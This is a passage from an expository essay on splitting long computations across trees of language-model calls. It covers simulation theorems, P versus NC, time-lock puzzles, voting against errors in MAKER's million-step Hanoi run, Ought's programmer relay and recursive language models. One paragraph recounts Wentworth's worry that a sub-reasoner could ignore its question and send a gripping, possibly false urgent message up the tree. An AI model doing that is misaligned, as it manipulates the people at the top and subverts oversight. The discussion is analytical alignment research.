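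The same approach works for any function of the children's bits, because a polynomial can express any such function. The parent needs more multipliers than the polynomial's degree. At each level, the program only has to remember where it is in the tree and which multiplier it is using, which takes about log b bits. The total memory is therefore proportional to

b + (T/b) · log b,

and choosing b near √(T log T) balances the two terms. For a million steps the sum is about 7,400, compared with about a million for ordinary evaluation.

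The running time is impractically long. Williams notes that evaluating the polynomial at one point takes time 2^Θ(b), or 2 to the power of roughly a constant times b, which is on the order of 10^1,400 for b = 4,600. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives a version that runs in polynomial time but borrows more memory. However, its running time is polynomial in the size of the whole tree, including a full table of every node's function, and Williams's tree is astronomically large when written out that way.

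The shared registers would also be a poor fit for people or language models. An evaluator would receive its children's answers mixed with numbers from elsewhere in the tree and would have to compute a polynomial on them, a task where judgement about the content of the messages could not help.

Cutting the run into blocks is still useful on its own. If an ordinary program stores the latest version of every tape block and works forward through the run, it always has the current head positions, so it doesn't have to guess or repeat any work. With three tapes and blocks of 1,000 cells, a million-step run takes about 1,000 calls. Each call reads about 3,000 cells and does 1,000 steps, regardless of tape length. Computing one cell per call would take at least a million calls, even with stored answers.

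### Limits of the theorem, and results since

Williams's theorem covers multitape machines and fixed circuits, but not machines that can jump to any address in memory, unless the program's pattern of reads and writes can be worked out in advance. On such a machine, one block of b steps can depend on so many earlier blocks that its evaluator would have too many messages to read. An agent that follows pointers through a large store is closer to this kind of machine.

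The theorem also doesn't cover randomised computation, which matters for language models that sample their answers. Williams's evaluators recompute the same block many times and need the same result each time. Ben Daniel points out in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) that a randomised machine would have to use the same coin tosses on every recomputation. He proves that randomised machines with a bounded chance of error, and quantum machines, need at most about T / √(log T) memory. For a million steps, that saves a factor of four or five, whereas Williams saves a factor of over 200 for deterministic machines. Daniel's method counts exactly how many sequences of coin tosses lead to acceptance, and he shows that doing this in memory T^(1−ε) would refute the Weak Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard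 satisfiability problems are. Unless that assumption is false, any method that reduces the memory for randomised machines to T^(1−ε) has to use the bound on errors.

In practice, a builder can avoid the problem by deriving each call's random choices from the text of its question, so that the same question always gets the same answer, even if that answer was never stored.

Ben Daniel's November paper still gives √(T log T) as the bound for deterministic machines. The factor of √(log T) would disappear if Tree Evaluation needed only logarithmic memory, but the best known bound is log n · log log n, according to *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026). Progress has been faster on single-tape machines, for which the bound had been √T since the 1960s. Williams had asked whether the exponent could go below one half, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that OpenAI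 released in October, includes a simulation with exponent two fifths. For a million steps, that is about 256 cells instead of 1,024, again ignoring constants.

### P, NC and problems that resist parallel work

Midpoint guessing, doubling tables and the Dymond–Tompa simulation all reduce serial time, but the number of calls they make can grow exponentially. It is not known whether a tree can keep both low. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log n, where n is the length of the input. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do all the processors' work in turn. Nobody has proved whether P = NC, though most complexity theorists expect that some problems in P have no fast parallel method.

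Alternating machines with logarithmic memory, which correspond to trees with very short contexts, solve exactly the problems in P. In 1981, Walter Ruzzo proved that if their running time must also be polynomial in log n, they solve exactly the problems in NC. So if P = NC, trees with equally short contexts and very little nesting could solve every problem in P.

A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is circuit evaluation, which asks for the output of a Boolean circuit on given inputs. Every polynomial-time computation translates into it, because a small group of gates can compute each entry in the table of tape cells. Every group has the same wiring, so a program can lay out all the gates in parallel, but finding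 the last gate's output seems to require computing the rows one after another.

However, the fact that a problem seems serial is only weak evidence that it is. Bipartite matching is the task of pairing off two groups, such as workers and jobs, given a list of acceptable pairs. Researchers had asked since the 1980s whether the problem is in NC. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf showed in June 2026 that it is. Bipartite matching was not known to be P-complete, so the result doesn't affect P versus NC.

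Proofs that a problem in P can't have a shortcut are rare, and the bounds they give are modest. Williams's theorem implies that some problems solvable in memory n take nearly n² time on a multitape machine. In November, Majumdar (2026) proved a similar bound for a problem studied since the 1960s, in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines*. The problem is whether a pushdown automaton, the machine with a stack described earlier, can get from a given control state to another. The best known methods take time close to N³, where N is the automaton's size.

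Majumdar's proof packs any run of T steps into an automaton of size roughly √T, so a method that took much less than N² time on an automaton of size N would run the original computation faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows. In a recursive system, a small set of rules and a stack can therefore encode a run about as long as the square of the number of rules. The problem is also P-complete. But the N² bound is on total work, and it does not determine how much of that work could happen at the same time.

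### Repeated squaring

The best-known candidate for a computation that parallel work can't speed up is the squaring job with a much larger divisor. Squaring a number x and keeping the remainder after division by N, T times over, gives

x^(2^T) mod N.

Anyone who knows the factors of N can take a shortcut in this calculation. If N is the product of two primes p and q, and x shares no factor with N, then x raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves remainder 1 after division by N. The exponent 2^T can therefore be replaced by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which takes about log T squarings to find. The number of multiplications needed to raise x to this smaller exponent depends on the length of N, not on T.

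For example, take N = 77 = 7 × 11, x = 2 and T = 10. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, the same answer.

If N has 2,048 bits and there are a trillion rounds of squaring, someone who knows N's factors needs only about 3,100 multiplications. Without the factors, no known method avoids doing the trillion squarings in order. A tree can speed up each squaring by splitting the digits among many reasoners, but this doesn't reduce the number of rounds, and a doubling table that could reduce it would need up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ entries. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this gap to make time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that nobody can open it until a chosen amount of computing time has passed.

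The gap is a conjecture. A large enough quantum computer could factor N and use the shortcut. A proof that no fast parallel method exists, even when T is only polynomial in the length of N, would also prove P ≠ NC, so such a proof is probably far off. A fast parallel method is not known to imply P = NC, because nobody has shown repeated squaring to be P-complete.

The hidden shortcut also makes repeated squaring a good test of whether a tree can carry out long serial work. The tester picks two large primes, gives the tree only their product, and uses them to check the tree's answer with a few thousand multiplications. The reasoners must work without a computer, since a laptop can do a million of these squarings in seconds.

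## Stopping errors from accumulating over many steps

A chain of dependent calls gives the right answer only if every call gets its step right, apart from lucky cancellations. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a run of T steps succeeds with probability

p^T.

If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a run of a thousand steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of a million steps succeeds about once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts. An even chance of success over a million steps requires an error rate of about seven per ten million steps. A tree of managers has the same problem, because all its leaves must be correct and the managers can also miscopy a state. Hubinger's proofs avoid the problem by assuming a human who never makes mistakes.

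### Voting on each step

The usual remedy is to settle each step by a vote before the next one starts. Several fresh reasoners get the same question, and a program accepts the first answer that leads every other by k votes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) calculated how reliable this makes a run, assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

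Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with m votes against it and m + k for it. Its probability is p^(m+k) · (1−p)^m. If every vote in the sequence is swapped, the wrong answer wins, with probability (1−p)^(m+k) · p^m. The first number is always (p/(1−p))^k times the second, so those are the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is therefore

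1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k).

Here is what that gives for 1,048,575 steps when each vote is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | practically none |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 99, so the required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of 16 would protect a run of 10³⁰ steps, which is far longer than anyone could run in practice. Recomputing cell by cell with stored answers means protecting about T² answers instead of T, which roughly doubles k. The votes on one step can run in parallel, so voting adds little serial time.

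Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If each vote is right 60% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, a million-step run needs a lead of about 40 votes at each step, which takes about 200 votes to reach. At 50%, voting doesn't help. If the wrong votes are scattered, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

The steps also have to be small, because a vote counts only if it matches other votes exactly. A reasoner who does 1,000 steps with 99% accuracy on each gets the whole block right about once in 23,000 tries, and the wrong blocks nearly all differ from one another. The formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that voting on blocks of that size takes more than ten thousand times as much computation as voting on single steps. The earlier calculation that favored long blocks, because they require less copying of the state, did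 not include errors.

The way a tree combines votes can also change the result. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of collecting nine votes through three team leads. If each lead passes up only its team's majority verdict, the overall majority can lose. For example, five right votes split 3, 1 and 1 across the teams win only one of the three teams. If each lead instead passes up its team's vote count, which takes two bits, the result is the same as if one supervisor had read all nine votes.

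### A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

Meyerson's team tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

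The team's system, MAKER, passes the whole state along and asks for one move per call. Each call gets the rules, the previous move, the position of all 20 disks and a complete strategy:

- If the previous move did not move disk 1 (the smallest), move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

The call returns a move and the resulting position. An ordinary program builds the questions, counts the votes and passes the winning position on.

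The team first measured how often various models made errors on a random sample of single steps. Small models did about as well as much more expensive reasoning models. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and saved thousands of dollars compared with the others. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but the service hosting it was less reliable. In two separate runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were close to independent.

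The calculated lead was three votes, so the full run needed at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest response in the first round was 256 tokens, so the run probably produced at least 800 million tokens. For each step, the system drew the first vote without random sampling and the others with a little randomness. Votes had to agree on both the move and the new position.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by listing a disk twice. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, against about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Few responses were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The larger benefit was fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would produce one or two such steps in the whole run, but there were many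 more when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. The correct move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. Some calls read the third peg's list from the wrong end, took its top disk to be 14, and moved disk 13 onto it. They disagreed about which end of the list to write disk 13 on, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. With three answers and a winning margin of three, the correct one can have had at most ten of the 18 votes. If the program had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together and the vote would have been about even.

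So the run succeeded partly because the wrong votes happened to disagree on a detail. It is still strong evidence that state passing with votes can keep a very long run correct when someone has already written down the procedure. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) similarly describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Hanoi also has a shortcut for finding which disk moves at step n without simulating the earlier moves. The disk's number is the position, counting from the right, of the rightmost 1 in n written in binary.

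### Models that execute machines step by step

*Turing Machine Evaluation for Large Language Model* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a single model gets without votes or fresh contexts. Its benchmark, TMBench, uses tag systems, which are as powerful as Turing machines but simpler to describe. A tag system is a queue of letters with one rule per letter. At each step, the model looks up the rule for the first letter, adds that rule's letters to the end of the queue, and deletes the first two letters. If the rules turn A into D and D into E, the queue ACDE becomes DED, then DE, then E, and stops because fewer than two letters are left.

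In the benchmark, each model runs 100 random five-letter tag systems for up to 30 steps each. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94 without an error, Grok 3 completed 86, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69 and GPT-4.1 26. Gemini's score implies about two errors per thousand steps, or more if many of the systems halted early. In a longer test, Gemini ran ten systems for up to 1,000 steps each. Its earliest failure came at step 16 and its latest at step 683. If errors were independent and occurred at about two per thousand steps, requiring one answer to lead by three votes at each step would give a million-step run about a 99% chance of finishing without an error.

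Within one long context, they don't behave as if they were independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks with two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1, and found that a formula like p^T fitted the results badly. They propose that small errors in a model's attention add up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length c of the task, a noise rate r, and a number q of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2 it simplifies to

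1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)).

With r = 0.0001, Raju and Netrapalli's model gives an accuracy of almost 100% at length 20, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were also 63%, it would be 91% at length 20 and 40% at length 200. If the model is right, short answers are more reliable than independent errors would imply, which is a good reason to start a fresh context at every step. Their tasks included the Towers of Hanoi with the rule for each move supplied, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

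These models are now old, and I expect current ones would last much longer on the same tests. Newer systems still do worse on longer problems in related tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models failed to evaluate deep circuits without tools, but their success rate per step held much steadier when they could write and run code. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on building simulated 3D mechanisms in which each stage sets off the next. By 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen to about a fifth of its score on short chains, though it fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool. Building a stage is much harder than carrying out one step of a Turing machine, so these figures aren't comparable with TMBench's.

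When a step is purely mechanical, running code is the better choice. If a step has few enough possible cases, a builder can test the model on all of them beforehand instead of voting, as Schuurmans and colleagues did with their queue machine. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) does the same for a universal machine with 1,857 possible cases, and extends the result from Gemini 1.5 Pro to one of Meta's Llama 4 models.

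### Correlated mistakes

Voting doesn't help on a step where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. If one step in every hundred thousand is like this on average, a million-step run will have about ten of them. The chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000, however many votes each step gets.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line of cells swap sides. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move per call, as in MAKER. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. On Checkers Jumping, the models were almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. They typically miscounted a long row of identical checkers; o4-mini tended to leave one out, and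 GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

The table shows how often runs succeeded when the system decided individual steps by vote, with a lead of three votes needed to win, and when it used lookahead on disputed steps.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Votes on single steps | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
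| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers a side and never with 15, so the number of steps didn't cause the failures. A small test could easily miss this, because a few hundred steps sampled from a much longer run may not include any of the bad ones.

With lookahead, the system prompts the model for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any answer that contradicts moves already made and takes a vote on the rest. On GPT-5.2's worst step in the 15-checker puzzle, the model was right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Lookahead also uses more tokens, about seven million per run for o4-mini at 13 checkers, against 1.5 million for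 plain voting. The best step size is therefore sometimes slightly larger than the smallest possible one.

Easier options include mixing models, which should prevent some shared mistakes because different models struggled with largely different steps. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, since Hanoi's numbered disks were much easier to copy. Raju and Netrapalli similarly found that labelling each digit with its place in multiplication made Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was without labels.

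Agreement among voters is weak evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that if errors are correlated, majority voting keeps some chance of error no matter how many agents vote. It also shows that a unanimous yes can be a warning sign if agents agree more on bad proposals than on good ones. Similarly, with 17 checkers a side, 17 GPT-5.2 votes on one step were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes to 70 for disagreements to show up and trigger lookahead.

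Once a vote accepts a wrong position, later calls treat it as given, much as a bug persisted through a relay of programmers. Errors can also be correlated between steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), about agents that work out sales tax, notes that one wrong classification biases later decisions on rates and exemptions. It also notes that whole runs can succeed more often than p^T predicts when errors cluster on the same hard cases.

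### Open-ended steps and wrong plans

In many tasks, no step has an answer with only one correct wording. Two good summaries of a document almost never match word for word, so a summary would rarely get k votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but any mistakes that model makes affect every vote it counts.

Someone also has to find the small steps. MAKER's designers supplied them. In a preliminary experiment, the same team had gpt-4.1-mini propose ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, with other calls voting on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit product right and 95% of the six-digit ones. The result is encouraging, but people have known how to split up multiplication for centuries. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems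 can't be split this way, or whether finding the split would take too much computation.

Voting also can't correct a bad plan. MAKER's strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions lead to 2,097,151 legal moves that move the whole tower to the second peg instead of the third. Every vote could be unanimous, because each call would be following its instructions perfectly.

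Models that choose their own plan one step at a time have a related problem. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that they tend to make a short-sighted choice early and rarely recover from it, even when the rules are fixed and fully known. Searching several moves ahead and scoring whole sequences of moves made recovery much more common.

Knowing that the final answer is wrong doesn't show where the run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the step at which a long agent run first failed. They were much better at telling whether a run contained an error than at finding it. On software engineering runs, the two open-weight models picked the exact step only 18% and 19% of the time. Asking another copy of the model to reread the whole run is therefore a poor way to find the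 bad step. An adversary rewarded for exposing the error may do better.

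## Trials with people, language models and software agents

MAKER made its million Hanoi moves by following a strategy that its designers had written in advance. Most intellectual work has no list of steps to follow, and when Ought divided such work among people in 2018, they left most of it unfinished.

### Programmers in relay

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a short program. One is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player got the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. This continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

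Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles in this way. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. At that rate, all 40 puzzles would take one person 13 to 60 hours, so a programmer in the middle of that range would have finished them in less time than the relay spent. The comparison is loose because Ought never ran a rigorous test against solo players and the relay averaged only about seven turns per puzzle. Just 25 chains had more than five players.

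Players spent much of their time on handovers. One recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player got furthest when someone earlier had left a small, self-contained task. In a puzzle about primes, for example, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast primality test, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. Players also started labelling their notes so that others could see what to skip, and on some puzzles they spent whole turns tidying up.

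The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress but never got the answer, probably because of one wrong line in their program. The program used true-or-false values to record which digits a number contained, and this line marked the first digit as false. The program was too long for anyone to read and check in ten minutes, so nobody fixed the bug.

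The relay was a chain with a rewritable store, not a tree. It also didn't test self-contained sub-questions, because every player could see the whole puzzle. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software in which each user answers one sub-question of a tree without seeing the others.

Ought concluded from the relay only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these puzzles in relay than alone. Practised teams might learn to divide the work better. Ben Goldhaber, who led the trial, later said that it hadn't revealed much about factored cognition in general, since the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been at fault. That caution seems right, but the trial does show that workers can use up their whole context reading the state, even when the state is only a few pages of notes and code.

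### Wentworth's criticism

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the failure was predictable. In 2022 he argued, in what he labelled a one-sided rant, that anyone who has worked in a company already knows how badly people split up cognitive work. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that most people in real bureaucracies mean well, but that bureaucracies are still incompetent because good coordination is scarce. For example, he expects a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together to do worse than an owner who also knows the law, even though anyone who could close that gap would make a lot of money.

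Wentworth also passed on one player's account of the relay. According to that player, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. If all four solutions came about that way, they are not evidence in favour of splitting the work. In Ought's records of at least one puzzle, though, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer.

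Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had also expected the relay to struggle. Before anyone played, he guessed that one hard puzzle might take 1,500 players, and that an easier one might be solved when the fifth player ignored the notes and worked out the answer. But he didn't think this was much evidence against trees of AI models. He argued that identical copies have less politics, and that a designer has to develop a working method only once for all of them, so it can be far more elaborate than anything a company could teach its staff. He also argued that the trees could be much larger, since 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per call approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ reasoners. Wentworth accepted the point about methods, but thought researchers should then make it a priority to test such methods on people. He was less persuaded by the argument from size, because real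 bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, objected that economists trace most of the waste in organisations to members wanting different things, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who did share a goal. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. They had trusted each other all along, but had no easy way to find out how much an outing was worth to one person and how much it harmed the others.

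Wentworth's other worry was about messages that spread because they are persuasive. A reasoner deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, every level passes it upward, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most gripping would reach the top. When a tree simulates a machine, each answer is a symbol, a number or a control state, which leaves no room for such a message.

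Most of the criticism concerns problems that someone first has to split. Wentworth agreed that many problems split well, and gave production lines as an example. But he argued that an alignment strategy built on splitting needs nearly every sub-problem to split, and that a single exception could ruin it. A Turing machine's run already comes in tiny pieces, so the criticism does not affect the theorems about trees. It does count against treating those theorems as evidence that trees can do research or write good contracts.

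### Training a model on its own decompositions

Wentworth also complained that, in the published successes, researchers had picked tasks that were easy to split and had programmed the splitting by hand. In an early test of amplification, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran experiments that fit this description, and they listed the same limitation.

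A short hand-written program took the place of the human expert. It chose sub-questions for each question and combined the answers. One network learned to imitate this program, so the researchers didn't have to run it every time. A second network, the model, learned to answer whole questions by imitating the answers that the first network produced with help from copies of the model. The model started with random answers and learned the easiest questions first, as in the idealised rounds described earlier. The researchers never trained it on a list of correct answers.

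| Task | How the expert splits a question | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a permutation of 64 items for up to 63 steps | Go halfway, then go the same distance again | 7,000 |
| Find the value of one of 64 variables, most of them defined from two earlier ones | Find the two earlier values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
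| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Set one open place to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The permutation task is a small serial computation. A permutation sends each item to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after k steps. To take 13 steps, the expert asks where the item is after six, asks where that item is after six more, and looks up the last step. These calls form the tree of managers with two children each, which is five calls deep for 63 steps.

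The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the expert program answered at most 24,000 calls. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because the model usually answers a question correctly only if it answers several easier ones correctly.

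The trained model reads the whole permutation and answers directly, without running a tree. Christiano and colleagues note that it will generally not follow the expert's decomposition. With only 64 possible states, a shortcut is available, since six doublings of the table cover 64 steps, and the model may have learned something similar. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to reproduce the results of a halving tree when the computation has a shortcut small enough for the network. It doesn't test repeated squaring modulo a large number, or whether people could supply the decompositions for real tasks.

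The training questions also had to include every sub-question that the expert might ask. Hubinger's proof requires the same. The researchers chose the mix of questions in their experiments to meet this requirement. That would be much harder for a task like comparing two designs for a city's transit system, the paper's main example of a realistic use.

Christiano and colleagues argued that inefficient teams of model copies can still be used for training. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the team still provides a useful training signal, and the next version of the model starts from that higher level. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one they can do in parallel.

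### Recursive models on satisfiability and Go

Besides proving their theorems, Yang and colleagues trained models that do use a tree when they answer, and tried them on two kinds of search.

One problem was satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. The puzzles are written as stories, such as one about scientists deciding whether to join a project, with conditions like "either Alice joins or Carol does not". Each call to the model receives the story and the decisions fixed so far. It simplifies the conditions, and if that doesn't settle the answer, it fixes one more decision and passes the rest to a new call. If that call finds no solution, the original call tries the opposite decision. Yang and colleagues generated examples of this procedure with a standard backtracking program and trained a language model with three billion parameters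 on them.

| Percentage correct | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 65 | 51 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The small model had trained only on easy and medium puzzles, so its score on the hard ones shows some ability to go beyond its training. But 64% isn't much on yes-or-no questions, since a model that solved 28 of the 100 hard puzzles and guessed at random on the rest would average the same. The other models are general-purpose systems from 2024 and 2025 with no special training on these puzzles, so we can't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of training on the puzzles using this table.

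The Go experiment is a fairer comparison. The task was to determine whether the player to move can force a win on a four-by-four board. Proving a win takes one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, while proving a loss requires showing that every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Yang and colleagues trained the same tiny network on the same proofs in three formats. The first kept the whole proof in a single context. PENCIL, described earlier, also used one context but erased finished parts. The recursive model used a fresh context for each board position.

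| Result | Whole proof in one context | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Final answer correct and proof valid | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Solver's proof reproduced exactly | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

Yang and colleagues replayed each proof to check that the moves were legal and that each verdict followed from the ones below it. The board is small and the answer is a single word, so a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut or at the end of a faulty proof. The model that kept everything in one context gave the right answer with an invalid proof on 39 of 256 positions, and the recursive model did so on six. Judged by final answers alone, all three models would seem to have learned the search. Tests of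 a tree on yes-or-no questions should therefore check the intermediate answers as well.

In the test with longer searches, the recursive proofs averaged 316 calls, compared with 35 in training. If mistakes were independent, a success rate of 38.5% would mean that roughly one call in 330 went wrong. That score is a little harsh, because a model's proof can differ from the solver's and still be valid. Requiring one answer to lead by two votes on each call would in principle remove nearly all the mistakes, provided the answers didn't all contain the same ones.

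These are real trees, many calls deep, with very short contexts, but they aren't good tests of serial computation. In both puzzles the branches are independent, so enough reasoners could explore them all at the same time. The longest chain of calls that have to wait for one another is only as long as the list of variables or the sequence of moves in the game.

### Long inputs and long dependent computations

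Two systems with nearly the same name test different things. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) deals with inputs that are too long for a model to read. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model little more than the text's length. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can send pieces to other model calls, in a loop if necessary. The replies are also stored in variables, so the top-level model doesn't have to read them all.

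The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in this arrangement, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-questions. The four tasks were answering questions about a codebase, answering questions from 1,000 documents, counting and comparing labelled items in a long list (OOLONG), and a harder version of OOLONG whose answers depend on pairs of items. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Code | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG with pairs |
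|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no sub-calls | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

On the document task, most of the improvement came from moving the text out of the context, since the version without sub-calls already scored 88. An ordinary coding agent that could read the text from a file scored 94, slightly better than any of the recursive versions. Recursion helped most on the pairs task, where the score kept rising with depth. That task has only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

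The results are good evidence that a shallow tree with a store can work through far more text than one model can read, but they provide little evidence about long serial computation. A question about pairs may take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but no comparison needs the result of another. The document questions do require a few steps in order, because one document may reveal what to look for in the next, but none of the four tasks resembles the squaring job.

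Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here the results are 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. Some of their functions call themselves with updated arguments. One sums the numbers from n down to 1 and passes its whole state as two numbers, the next number to add and the running total. Starting from (3, 0), it goes to (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6), so the answer is 6.

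They trained one network on the complete record of each evaluation. The other saw only the sub-problem that it was working on. Both networks were nearly perfect on records no longer than those in training, whose longest ran to 595 tokens. They differed sharply on longer ones:

| Length of the record, compared with the longest in training | Sees only the current sub-problem | Sees the whole record |
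|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

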